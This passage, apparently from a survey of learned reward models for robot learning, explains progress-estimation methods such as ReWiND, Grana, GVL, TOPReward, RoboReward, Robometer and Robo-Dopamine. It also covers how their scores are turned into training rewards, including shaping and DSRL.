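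where $p(s)$ estimates the probability that $s$ is further along than the start. Suppose $\alpha=1$ and the ranking rates an unfamiliar state as very advanced, with $p=0.88$, but the discriminator gives it only a 20 percent chance of coming from a demonstration. Its reward is $-0.13-1.39=-1.52$. A state with $p=0.5$ that the discriminator can't tell apart from the demonstrations earns $-0.69$, so the robot prefers the familiar state.

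On a real arm, Rank2Reward learned all six test tasks from video and images, each in under two hours of practice. GAIL learned to reach and push but failed to push around an obstacle, open a drawer or draw. In a sweeping task that Rank2Reward completed, GAIL left 60 percent of the objects on the table. However, the discriminator reintroduces some of GAIL's problems. Yang and colleagues report that it is sensitive to changes in the background, and each task needs its own reward.

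### ReWiND: playing successful videos backwards

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, kept the $t/T$ labels but made artificial failures by reversing part of a video. Suppose a 100-frame video shows a robot picking up a cup. Cut it at frame 60, just after the grasp, and append frames 59 down to 40. The result looks like a robot that grasped the cup and lost it. The labels rise to 0.60 and then fall to 0.40, so the network learns to lower its estimate when the robot undoes its work. In general, for a random cut $i$ and a random number $k$ of reversed frames, the sequence and its labels are

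$$o_1,\dots,o_i,o_{i-1},\dots,o_{i-k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac1T,\dots,\tfrac iT,\tfrac{i-1}{T},\dots,\tfrac{i-k}{T}.$$

The network also receives an instruction in words, and every frame of a video paired with the wrong instruction gets the label 0. Training used about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks, plus roughly 356,000 recordings from Open-X, a public collection of robot data.

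The researchers tested the reward on failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 new simulated tasks. The model's ranking of the attempts had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the correct ranking, compared with 0.56 when the model was trained without rewound videos. LIV scored $-0.32$ as released and 0.47 after fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. Robometer, a larger reward model covered in the next section, is also trained on rewound videos.

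An hour of practice with ReWiND's learned reward raised a two-armed robot's average success on five real tasks from 12 to 68 percent. With the competing reward that did best in simulation, success rose from 8 to 10 percent. The robot also received a bonus whenever a person watching the attempts signalled a success. In simulation, a policy that received only this bonus had a success rate near zero, so the learned reward's progress estimates must have contributed much of the improvement.

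Rewinding a video doesn't reproduce every failure. A rewound video of pouring shows water rising from the cup into the jug. Zhang and colleagues argue that such impossible sequences do no harm because the robot will never produce them. But a real spill, with water spreading over the table, resembles neither the original video nor the rewound one, so rewinding gives the network no example of a spill.

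### Where time is a poor measure of progress

**Waiting or searching.** Suppose a demonstrator spends 20 seconds looking for a cup and then 10 seconds picking it up. The progress label $t/T$ is already 0.67 when the hand starts to reach. If a second demonstrator sees the cup at once and also takes 10 seconds to pick it up, the same image is labeled 0. A network trained on both videos with squared error learns to predict the average, 0.33.

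A network that sees the whole sequence could also learn to count frames. When Zhang and colleagues gave ReWiND's network the position of every frame instead of only the first, the rank correlation between its scores and time rose from 0.79 to 0.85 on successful videos of new tasks. But a measure of how well it ordered failed and successful attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.71. They attribute this to a tendency to predict rising progress whatever the video shows.

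Many real demonstrations contain a mistake, such as dropping an object and picking it up again, and still end well. If frames are labeled by their position in the video and a cup slips at frame 60 of 100, frame 65 shows the cup on the table with the label 0.65, while frame 10 shows the same scene with the label 0.10. Training on the order of frames has the same problem, because a frame after the drop counts as better than one before it.

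When a task repeats a step, a single image may not show how far the task has progressed. Suppose a recipe calls for three scoops of flour from a large bag into an opaque pot. The camera sees the same bag, scoop and pot after each scoop, though progress is 1/3, then 2/3, then 1, so no function of a single image can return all three values. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe progress as dependent on history and not always visible in an image. A model that also looks at earlier frames may still miss the previous scoop if its window is short. ReWiND gave poor scores to a successful demonstration of scrubbing a plate, another repetitive task, but its developers attribute this to the hidden sponge, the camera angle and a lack of two-armed training data.

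### Stage labels and curves that fall

Dividing a task into stages limits how much waiting distorts the progress estimate. SARM, a 2025 reward model for long tasks, trains on recordings in which people have marked the stages, and predicts the current stage separately from the progress within it. If finding the cup is the first of four equal stages, it ends at a progress of 0.25 whether it took two seconds or twenty. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Grana* that SARM estimated progress in T-shirt folding more accurately than an earlier stage-based model whose output rose mostly in steps. But SARM's stage classifier is specific to one task, and stage boundaries alone don't show a failure within a stage.

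Grana, published in November 2026, adds labels for how well each part of a stage went. Annotators mark intervals in which the robot struggles, such as holding a screw at the wrong angle, and intervals in which it loses progress, such as dropping the screw. Progress within the stage rises 20 times as fast during normal work as during a struggle. A loss resets it to zero, and a new attempt rebuilds it. With $k$ of $K$ stages finished and progress $p$ in the current one, progress on the whole task is

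$$P=\frac{k+p}{K}.$$

In one recording, a robot assembling a model airplane had finished six of nine stages and was inserting a screw. The screw slipped after 8.3 seconds, when the progress label for that stage was 0.88. The label for overall progress fell from 0.76 to 6/9, or 0.67. It stayed there for the next 19 seconds while the robot picked up a drill, carried it to the empty hole, put it back and reached for the screw again. It then rose to 7/9, or 0.78, during the second attempt.

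Marking stages and mistakes took annotators 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 for scoring progress directly. The labels also improved an existing model, Robometer. On airplane assembly, it ranked well-executed moments above poorly executed ones 84 percent of the time after training on the new labels, compared with 64 percent after training on its original labels.

The Grana model itself is a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that first trains on 200 mostly short tasks. It receives a written list of the stages, picks the one in progress and estimates how far along it is. A new task therefore needs a new list but no new classifier. After training on 15 labelled recordings of each long task, the typical errors (root mean square, in stages) were:

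| Model | Airplane, 9 stages | Toy car, 10 stages |
|---|---|---|
| Grana | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Robometer | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| SARM2, a multi-task successor to SARM | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| SARM | 0.75 | 1.12 |

These errors measure agreement with curves built by Grana's own rules, so policy results are a useful second check. Cao and colleagues trained policies on recorded actions, weighting each action by how much it increased estimated progress. On each task, these policies succeeded in 7 of 12 trials, and policies trained on the same data without the weights succeeded in 5 of 12, a difference that chance could easily produce. A test on a tractor assembly task is more convincing. Completed assemblies rose from 2 of 10 to 9 of 10 when a version of Grana detected that the robot was stuck and chose among predicted outcomes of possible actions.

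Grana's formula assumes that finished stages stay finished, so a wing that falls off later would keep its credit. The model also uses only eight moments around the one it is scoring, some of which may come later in the recording. It could still miscount the scoops of flour if the earlier ones fall outside that window.

### A benchmark with real mistakes

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, October 2026) released ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 recordings of a real robot turning and pushing parcels, and scanning and storing medicine bottles. People marked the stages and every frame that belongs to a mistake, such as an empty grasp or a drop. Mistakes occur in 263 recordings, all of which end in success.

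During a mistake, the target in ReSTEP falls gradually, no faster than it had been rising, and then climbs to the end of the stage. Applied to the airplane screw, with equal shares for all nine stages, the labelling rules give these values for the whole task:

| Moment | Stage boundaries only | Grana | ReSTEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the screw slips | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Just after it slips | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
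| Just before the second attempt | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Screw inserted | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Before the second attempt, ReSTEP's value is below 0.67, the credit for six finished stages, even though all six are still finished. Grana's rule seems closer to what happened here, but the value probably shouldn't go back to zero when a half-folded towel slips a little. Errors measured against the two kinds of curve aren't comparable.

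Wang and colleagues also built a model, REMORA, for scenes that look alike at different stages. It keeps a small memory for each camera and updates it with every frame, so it can retain information from much earlier frames. It outputs a probability for each of 201 levels of progress instead of a single number. After a scoop of flour, the probabilities might peak at both 1/3 and 2/3. Averaging them would give 1/2, which is never correct, so REMORA picks the peak closest to its previous estimate.

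Picking peaks this way helped most where mistakes were common. On the bottle task, where 25 of 120 test recordings contain a mistake, the average error was 0.033 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.060 using the median of the model's probabilities. On the parcel task, where only one of 196 test recordings contains a mistake, the median had a slightly lower error.

REMORA has a less clear advantage over SARM, which was trained on the same targets. REMORA's average error was lower on parcels (0.011 against 0.018) but only slightly lower on bottles (0.033 against 0.035). SARM ordered the bottle frames more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.978 against REMORA's 0.959. These averages cover all frames, and mistakes make up only about 3 percent of the labelled bottle frames, so a model could miss most of the drops and still have a low average error. Wang and colleagues leave training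 a policy with REMORA's estimates to future work.

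## Vision-language models as reward models

Most of the rewards described so far need new demonstrations, videos or pictures for every task. A *vision-language model* (VLM) has already learned how words relate to images by training on a huge collection of captioned pictures. If a VLM can recognise that a mug is on a coaster, it could reward a robot for putting the mug there. The same model could reward any other task that a person can describe in a sentence, with no new data.

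Du and colleagues still fine-tuned Flamingo on labelled clips, but other researchers have tried to use VLMs exactly as they come.

### Comparing an image with a sentence

CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021, consists of two networks. One computes an embedding from an image and the other computes an embedding from a sentence. Training on captioned pictures moves each picture's embedding close to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this closeness directly as a reward. If $s$ is the embedding of the camera image and $g$ that of the task description, both scaled to length 1, the reward is

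$$r(s)=s\cdot g.$$

It equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Much of an image's embedding describes things that have nothing to do with the task, such as the floor. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore also tried adding a sentence for the neutral scene. For the task "a humanoid robot kneeling", that sentence is "a humanoid robot", with embedding $b$. The line $L$ through $b$ and $g$ represents the change from standing around to kneeling, and the adjusted reward is

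$$r(s)=1-\tfrac12\left\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L(s)+(1-\alpha)s-g\right\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_L(s)$ is the point on the line closest to $s$. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives back the plain similarity. Setting $\alpha=1$ keeps only the image's position along the line, which may discard something that matters. Values in between usually worked best, and the adjustment helped small models more than large ones.

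The main test trained a simulated humanoid with the plain similarity as its reward and one sentence describing each task. The humanoid learned five of eight poses perfectly, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It held its hands on its hips in 64 percent of trials, and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Standing with crossed arms looks much like ordinary standing, so CLIP may not distinguish the two. Standing on one leg may be impossible in that simulator because the humanoid's feet are round.

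The results depended heavily on the model and on how the simulated scene looked. Three smaller versions of CLIP all failed to teach kneeling, while the largest one succeeded every time. With the simulator's original colours and camera angle, the largest model succeeded only 36 percent of the time. More realistic colours raised this to 91 percent, and adding a better camera angle raised it to 100 percent.

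A person can recognise all of these poses in a single photograph. Robot manipulation often depends on smaller differences, and the similarity between images and sentences has worked less well there. When researchers tested LIV, the 2023 model that embeds sentences and images in one space, on a large collection of robot videos with written goals, its progress estimates were no better than random.

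### GVL: percentages for shuffled frames

A VLM that writes text can be prompted for a number. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduces Generative Value Learning (GVL), which gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a task description and 30 frames from a robot video and has it write a completion percentage for each frame.

Two simpler versions failed. When the model received one frame at a time, its percentages were inconsistent, and on one dataset their rank correlation with time was $-0.08$. When it received all the frames in order, its percentages rose steadily for almost any video, including videos of failures. Ma and colleagues suggest that the order acts as a cue because VLMs are trained on ordered video. ReWiND's network showed a similar tendency when it received the position of every frame.

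GVL removes the cue by shuffling the frames. It keeps the first frame in place and labels it as the start, because many videos, such as one of a drawer opening, look just as plausible backwards. The prompt, which *ROVER* (2025) reprints, also includes a warning that the robot's skill is unknown and that the robot may move further from the goal. With shuffling, the rank correlation on the same dataset was 0.74, and the scores of failed attempts no longer looked like those of successful ones.

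The method also accepts examples. Without any, its median correlation over 250 difficult two-armed tasks was only 0.12. Adding one example video per task, with its frames shuffled and labelled with the correct percentages, raised it to 0.37. Videos of people doing the task helped too. The examples go into the prompt, so the model needs no retraining, but having to collect them loses part of the advantage of specifying a task with only a sentence.

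Ma and colleagues used GVL's scores to train policies for a real two-armed robot from demonstrations. They weighted each recorded action by $e^{\tau(v_{k+1}-v_k)}$, where $v_k$ and $v_{k+1}$ are the estimated progress before and after the action and $\tau$ is a constant. The weighted policies did better than unweighted ones on four of seven tasks, equally well on one and worse on two. Over all 70 trials, the weighted policies scored about 40 points and the unweighted ones 37.5. On the two tasks where weighting hurt, opening a drawer and removing gears, the overhead camera didn't show the relevant detail clearly. GVL's scores had also correlated poorly with time on those tasks, so a user could have noticed the problem before training.

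GVL processes a whole recording at once, so it is better suited to sorting and weighting existing data than to evaluating a robot's attempt in progress. Stirring and wiping are also difficult for it, because their frames have no unique order.

### TOPReward: the probability of "True"

GVL worked much worse with the open models that a laboratory can run on its own computers. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that these models understand the videos well enough but are bad at writing numbers. Their method, first published in February 2026, avoids written answers altogether. The prompt shows the video so far, states that it shows a robot completing the given task, and asks whether the statement is true. A language model chooses each word from a probability distribution, so one can read off the probability of the word "True" without letting the model write anything.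 The reward at time $t$ is

$$r_t=\log p(\text{True}\mid\text{video up to }t,\ \text{instruction}).$$

If the probability is 2 percent early in the attempt and 50 percent later, the reward rises from $-3.9$ to $-0.7$. A curve with 15 points requires 15 runs of the model, each on a longer piece of the video than the last. The researchers chose "True" over other words, such as "Yes", because its probability differed most between successes and failures.

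Using the probability of the whole instruction given the video worked less well. If the task is to peel an apple, for example, the word "apple" becomes likely once an apple appears in the video, whether or not anyone has peeled it.

The score depends on the instruction. On 150 successful recordings, it averaged $-1.68$ with the correct instruction and $-5.04$ with an instruction from another task, which correspond to probabilities of about 19 percent and 0.6 percent. To draw progress curves, Chen and colleagues rescale each recording so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. These rescaled values can't serve as a reward during practice, because the robot doesn't know the highest score until the attempt is over, and because even a complete failure reaches 1.

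Like GVL, TOPReward has improved imitation on a real robot. Chen and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks on a small arm and weighted each stretch of a demonstration by

$$\min\left(e^{0.2\,(r_{t_k}-r_{t_{k-1}})},\ 2\right).$$

The rise from 2 to 50 percent gives a weight of 1.9, and a fall from 50 to 2 percent gives 0.53. The weighted policies did better than plain cloning on all six tasks, scoring 40.7 points out of 60, with partial credit, compared with 28.7. The largest gains, three points each, were in putting a doll in a box, picking up a cube and putting a cube in a cup.

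Small details of the prompt matter. Adding the formatting that chat models normally expect lowered TOPReward's scores considerably. Gemini's interface enforces this formatting, which may be why TOPReward did worse than GVL on Gemini 2.5 Pro but far better on open models.

### RoboReward: five scores and manufactured failures

The alternative is to train a VLM specifically as a reward model. The main obstacle is that public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A model trained only on successes can learn to give every attempt the maximum score.

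Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained models to watch a whole attempt and give one score at the end:

1. Nothing relevant to the goal has changed.
2. There is a small but insufficient change towards it.
3. There is good progress, but a major requirement is violated.
4. Only one minor requirement is missing.
5. The final state satisfies every requirement.

They chose this five-level progress scale after an experiment in simulation. Policies learned much more slowly from a model trained to predict success or failure than from one trained to predict progress. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale and are easier for people to apply consistently.

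To get failures, the researchers kept the successful videos and changed the instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is partial progress for "place the pepper on the shelf", since the robot did pick up the pepper, and a failure for "clean the pot". Language models wrote the new instructions, and a VLM rejected those whose score didn't fit the video. The researchers also cut successful videos short to show the right task left unfinished. A separate collection, RoboArena, supplied real failures scored by people. The training set contained 45,072 scored examples, and the models trained on it have 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

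Both tricks reuse videos in which the robot succeeds, so neither adds footage of events such as a dropped cup or a torn bag. The invented instructions mainly train the model to use the text, and the cut videos train it to detect when the end is missing.

The real-robot trials used an arm with six joints and two tasks that were new to the reward model. Each run started from a pretrained policy that almost always failed. The training algorithm, DSRL, leaves such a policy's weights alone and learns which random noise to feed into it, so that its better behaviours come out more often. Lee and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for reasoning about robots, and with a person who marked each attempt as a success or failure. The success rates over 20 trials were:

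| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward clearly beat Gemini on the monkey task. Gemini's improvement on the drawer task, from 10 to 45 percent, was substantial, though Lee and colleagues call it minimal. The person's labels gave the best results on both tasks, but with 20 trials, either gap over RoboReward could be due to chance.

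### Robometer: progress and comparisons together

RoboReward needs a score for every training example, but real failures are hard to score. If a robot grasps a cup, drops it and knocks it away, nobody can say with confidence whether the task was 30 or 50 percent done at the twentieth second. It is much easier to say that another attempt, in which the cup reached the shelf, was better. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains one model on both scores and comparisons between attempts.

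The RBM-1M dataset contains over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people in kitchens and elsewhere. It includes successful robot demonstrations, simulated attempts, and failures that other groups recorded while testing policies. Some of the failures have a partial score, but many are labeled only as failures.

Robometer starts from the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an open VLM. During training it receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. The videos have equal length so that the model can't use length to judge which is better. A learned marker follows each frame of the first video, and small additional networks turn the model's internal state at that marker into an estimate of progress and a probability of success. Another marker, after both videos, yields the probability that the first attempt was better. The model processes its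 input from left to right, so an estimate for one frame can't depend on later frames.

The training loss has one part for each output:

$$L=L_{\text{progress}}+L_{\text{success}}+L_{\text{preference}}.$$

**Progress.** For successful recordings, the target is again $t/T$, but the model doesn't predict this number directly. It assigns probabilities $\hat p_{t,i}$ to ten levels $z_i$ between 0 and 1, and a target halfway between two levels counts as half of each. With $y_{t,i}$ for these target shares, the loss is

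$$L_{\text{progress}}=-\frac1T\sum_{t}\sum_{i}y_{t,i}\log\hat p_{t,i}.$$

At inference, the estimate is the average $\sum_i z_i\,\hat p_{t,i}$. This average can be wrong on repeated steps, such as the scoops of flour, so REMORA picks a peak of $\hat p_t$ for those steps instead.

The success target is 1 for the last frame and 0 for the others, and the rare positive frames get more weight. Operators often keep recording after they finish the task, so the researchers looked at ten recordings from each data source to find where the task ended.

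The preference loss is $-\log q$ when the first video is better and $-\log(1-q)$ when it isn't, where $q$ is the predicted probability that the first video is better. A video of a failure without a progress label can be used in this loss but not in the progress loss.

The pairs come from three sources:

- Two attempts at the same task with different outcomes, such as a demonstration and an unlabelled failure.
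- Attempts at two different tasks, with the instruction for one of them. The matching video is the better one, and every frame of the other gets a progress target of 0.
- A piece of a successful video and a rewound version of it, with falling progress targets as in ReWiND.

In T-REX, the comparison loss acts directly on the reward and pushes up the total for the better recording. Robometer's comparisons have a separate output, so they affect the progress estimates only through the network that both outputs share. This indirect influence still seems to be enough to improve the estimates. On scenes absent from the training data, adding comparisons and real failures quadrupled the average gap between the final scores of successful and failed attempts.

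### Robometer on real robots

Liang and colleagues also tested the reward with DSRL on $\pi_0$, a general-purpose policy for robot arms. Robometer supplied a reward at every step and determined when the robot had finished. A person was needed only to put the objects back between attempts. On a single-stage task, success rose from 20 to 85 percent within 45 minutes with Robometer, and it rose to 55 percent with RoboReward. For a two-stage task, a VLM split the instruction into stages, and Robometer's success estimate determined when the robot moved on to the next one. Success rose from 20 to 70 percent with Robometer but stayed at 20 percent with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the highest reward when the robot worked on the wrong object, which also ended attempts too early.

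Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference on the two-stage task is hard to attribute to luck. But the comparison used a smaller RoboReward model than the one in Lee and colleagues' own trials. RoboReward was also trained to score finished attempts, while here it had to provide rewards during each attempt and detect success. The results show that Robometer works better for this kind of automatic practice, but not necessarily that it judges finished attempts better.

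Robometer also helped when the robot learned from demonstrations without any practice. The researchers trained policies on a mixture of good and careless demonstrations for an arm that doesn't appear in the dataset. Policies trained with Robometer's rewards succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative.

### Predicting the change between two moments

Robometer estimates how far along an attempt is. A model can instead look at two images and estimate how much closer the later one is to the goal. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, built such a model, VLAC. For frames $i$ and $j$ of a successful video with $T$ frames, its training label is

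$$c_{i,j}=\frac{j-i}{T-i},$$

the share of the remaining work that happens between the two frames. The label is negative if $j$ comes before $i$, so every pair also provides an example of lost progress when the order is reversed. If fewer than 1 percent of the pixels differ, the label is 0, which stops a motionless robot from earning progress. Five percent of the pairs come with the wrong instruction and also get 0.

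Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, changed the rule for lost progress. They divide a gain by the distance left to the goal, as VLAC does, but they divide a loss by the distance already covered. In a 100-frame video with steady progress, the two rules give these labels:

| From frame to frame | VLAC | Robo-Dopamine |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60 to 20 | −1 | −0.67 |
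| 90 to 10 | −8 | −0.89 |

Robo-Dopamine's labels stay between $-1$ and 1. Total progress rebuilt from a series of predicted changes stays between 0 and 1, even if the predictions are wrong.

Small errors still add up over hundreds of steps, so the model averages three estimates of total progress. The first adds up the changes so far, the second compares the current images with the start, and the third compares them with a picture of the goal. In an unfamiliar scene, the last two estimates tend to disagree. When they do, an optional check shrinks the update so that a wrong high score has less effect.

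The two models also differ in their training data and inputs. VLAC was trained on about 3,000 hours of human video and 1,200 hours of public robot data. It takes an instruction and, optionally, one example of the task. The same design can also output robot commands as text. Robo-Dopamine was trained on about 3,400 hours of video in which people had marked the key steps. It uses several cameras, including one on the wrist, so an object that the gripper hides from the main camera is often still visible. But it needs a goal image, and Tan and colleagues fine-tuned it on one demonstration of each new task. Without that demonstration, the success rate on three of their tasks fell from 85 to 63 percent.

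Zhai and colleagues report that VLAC raised success on four real tasks from about 30 to about 90 percent within 200 attempts, and to as much as 100 percent when people stepped in to help. The policy had started from nearly 100 demonstrations.

With Robo-Dopamine, success on eight real tasks reached 95.2 percent after about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour of practice. ConRFT, which gives a reward only for success, reached 68 percent, but it used its own training method, so the reward may not account for the whole difference. In simulation, the final success rates were nearly equal, at 81.0 and 79.9 percent, although robots with the dense reward needed about 30 percent fewer attempts to get close to their final level. Part of Robo-Dopamine's advantage also comes from using its progress estimate as a potential for reward shaping, which the next section explains.

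### SOLE-R1: reasoning in text before scoring

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to describe what has changed before scoring progress. At each scoring step, the model receives the goal, the first frame, the most recent frames and its previous estimate. It then writes a short account, for example that the gripper has moved closer to the cup but the cup hasn't moved, and ends with a progress score between $-100$ and 100.

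The training data includes 1.2 million such accounts from about 41,000 videos. In simulation, the researchers inserted random actions into good demonstrations and calculated progress from the distances between gripper, object and goal. For real videos, they reversed some stretches and calculated progress from the order of the frames. The model first learned to imitate the written accounts. But the final number makes up only a few words of each answer, so imitation puts little weight on getting it right. The researchers then trained the model itself with reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly for accurate numbers.

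The robots in the experiments started with random movements and had no demonstrations, success labels or rewards other than those from the model being tested. Learning this way is much harder than improving a policy that already works one time in five. With SOLE-R1 as the reward model, the robots reached at least 50 percent success on 24 of 40 tasks, most of them simulated. They did so on 7 tasks with GPT-5 and on 5 with Gemini. With specialised models that give a score without written reasoning, such as Robometer and RoboReward, they had almost no success outside one group of simulated tasks.

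That result is consistent with Robometer's 85 percent. A pretrained policy such as $\pi_0$ already reaches for objects and sometimes finishes the task, so the reward only has to favour its better attempts. A random policy spends its first hours in situations that look little like any robot video. The reward then has to increase when the gripper moves slightly closer to a handle, without giving high scores to odd positions.

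The written reasoning probably contributes to the result, since a version without it gave flatter and noisier scores and led to less learning. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro is less informative about current models, because both date from 2025. SOLE-R1 still failed on 16 tasks. In these failures it mostly detected that the robot hadn't succeeded, but its scores were too flat for the robot to learn from. It also missed brief events and misread objects partly out of view.

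### When the score has to arrive

A large model that takes a quarter of a second per score can't keep up with a robot that sends 20 commands a second. Most learning algorithms store attempts and train on them later, which makes the delay less of a problem. Rocamonde and colleagues scored stored images in batches, and RoboReward runs only once per attempt. Robometer has to run again for every new frame, each time on a sample of eight frames that includes the first and the current one.

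Generating reasoning text lengthens the delay, because the model produces it word by word. SOLE-R1 can therefore score less often than the robot acts, and linear interpolation supplies the rewards in between. If it scores once a second and the robot drops and catches a cup between scores, the interpolated reward will still show steady progress. When the reward model decides whether an attempt is over, the robot keeps moving until the answer arrives and may undo its own success.

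Zhai and colleagues dedicated one graphics processor to VLAC's reward model and two more to the policy. Lee and colleagues judged their labelling process, which uses several language models, too slow to run while the robot practises, so they used it to produce training data for a model that needs only a single pass.

### What a camera and a sentence leave out

None of these models measures touch or force. Liang and colleagues list contact forces, grasp stability and compliance (how much something gives way under pressure) among the things Robometer can't observe. Robometer may therefore reward a bad grip until the object visibly slips. Similarly, a plug resting in its socket looks almost the same as one that has clicked into place, and a paper cup squeezed slightly too hard looks fine until it buckles. Adding cameras reveals hidden objects but doesn't show how hard the gripper's fingers press.

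The task description can also be incomplete. "Pull the drawer out" doesn't specify how far, and "pour water into the cup" mentions neither the amount nor the table. Rocamonde and colleagues expect better models to fix many of the failures they saw, but not this one, because the missing information isn't in the text. A model can guess the missing details from what people usually want, but the guess may be wrong for a particular kitchen. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest having the model and the user work out the details in a dialogue, and monitoring the trained robot separately.

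Other systems take more input from the user than a sentence. Robo-Dopamine takes a picture of the goal, VLAC can take an example video, and Grana takes a written list of stages. A longer instruction also helps, but only if the model can check it against the image, which is hard for an amount such as 200 ml.

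## Turning a score into a training signal

A progress model can score every frame correctly and still teach a robot to stop just short of finishing. Whether it does depends on how the designer turns the scores into rewards. Suppose a robot can gain 0.1 of progress per step, and an attempt ends when the robot finishes or after 100 steps. One policy finishes in ten steps, and another stops at 0.9 and waits. Without discounting, their total rewards are:

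| Reward at each step | Finish in 10 steps | Stop at 0.9 and wait |
|---|---|---|
| Current progress | 5.5 | 86.4 |
| Change in progress | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Current progress minus 1 | −4.5 | −13.6 |

In the first row, the robot that finishes earns $0.1+0.2+\dots+1.0$, and then its rewards stop. The waiting robot earns 4.5 over its first nine steps and 0.9 for each of the other 91. If the reward is the change in score, waiting earns nothing, so finishing earns 0.1 more. Subtracting 1 at every step penalizes waiting.

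### Robo-Dopamine and the "semantic trap"

Without discounting, the change in progress is exactly a potential-based shaping bonus, with the progress estimate as the potential $\Phi$. With a discount factor below 1, an extra term appears, as it did in VIP's reward:

$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\left[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\right]+(1-\gamma)\Phi(s').$$

The bracketed part is the shaping bonus, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The last term rewards the robot for being in a state with high progress. With $\gamma=0.99$ and progress of 0.9, this term is 0.009 per step.

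Tan and colleagues argue that earlier progress rewards went wrong here. A robot that earns the plain change in progress is really maximising its accumulated progress over time, so it may prefer a safe, nearly finished state to a risky last step. They call this the semantic trap. Their reward for Robo-Dopamine is instead

$$r=r_{\text{gold}}+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $r_{\text{gold}}$ is 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. Hovering at 0.9 now costs 0.009 per step, and the shaping terms cancel over the attempt, so only the completion bonus affects which policy is best.

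The extra term alone doesn't make hovering the better choice in the ten-step example. With $\gamma=0.99$, the plain change in progress gives a return of 0.96 for finishing and 0.86 for stopping. Risk has a larger effect. Suppose a plug is at its socket with a progress of 0.9, and a final push succeeds 80 percent of the time but otherwise knocks the plug to the floor, with no time to retry. The push changes progress by $0.8\times0.1-0.2\times0.9=-0.1$ on average, so the robot does better by waiting, even without discounting. Under Robo-Dopamine's reward, the expected return is 0.8 higher for pushing than for waiting, provided that the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the attempt, as shaping requires. Real attempts end, so they need this condition, which Tan and colleagues' proof avoids by assuming that attempts run forever.

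In tests on three real tasks, removing the policy-invariant shaping lowered the average success rate from 85.0 to 41.3 percent. The robots reached states that were good enough and stayed there. The replacement reward, the plain change in progress, also lacks a completion bonus, so discounting may not explain the whole drop.

### Ending the attempt

A designer can also leave progress out of the reward and subtract 1 at each step until the robot succeeds. This favours fast policies and needs only a success detector. But if a serious failure also ends the attempt, the robot can lose less reward by failing early, for example by throwing the cup off the table at step 3 instead of taking ten steps to pour properly. The usual remedy is a large penalty for failure.

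A false detection has a similar effect. Suppose the reward is −1 at every step except the last step of a successful attempt, where it is 0. A real success at step 10 then scores −9. If the detector wrongly reports success at step 5, the robot scores −4 and learns to repeat whatever it was doing. The attempt also stops there, so the robot gets no practice at the second half of the task. If the detector misses a real success, the robot keeps getting −1 at each step.

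Robo-Dopamine can make this error too, because it gives the completion bonus automatically once estimated progress reaches 0.95. If true progress is 0.9, an overestimate of 0.05 triggers the bonus. Shaping doesn't correct such errors, because it preserves the policy that is optimal under the faulty bonus.

### Steering a pretrained policy

Once the reward is settled, the most direct way to use it is to let the robot practise with it. Many robots now start from a *diffusion policy*, which has learned from demonstrations to turn a list of random numbers, $w$, into plausible motor commands by removing noise in several steps. Training such a policy further with reinforcement learning is awkward because the learning signal has to pass back through every step.

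DSRL, the algorithm behind the real-robot results of RoboReward and Robometer, avoids this. It comes from Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*. If the denoising steps add no further randomness, the state $s$ and the starting noise $w$ fully determine the action, $a=\pi(s,w)$. So DSRL freezes the diffusion policy and trains a much smaller network to choose $w$. From that network's point of view, the frozen policy is just part of the environment, and the reward for choosing $w$ is

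$$r^{W}(s,w)=r\left(s,\pi(s,w)\right).$$

Suppose the demonstrations show a mug being grasped sometimes by the handle and sometimes by the rim, depending on the noise $w$. If rim grasps keep failing, the small network learns to pick noise that leads to handle grasps. One version of the algorithm also exploits the overlap between choices of $w$, many of which produce nearly the same action. It first learns how good each action is, then uses that to rate noise the robot has never tried. This halved the practice needed on one simulated task.

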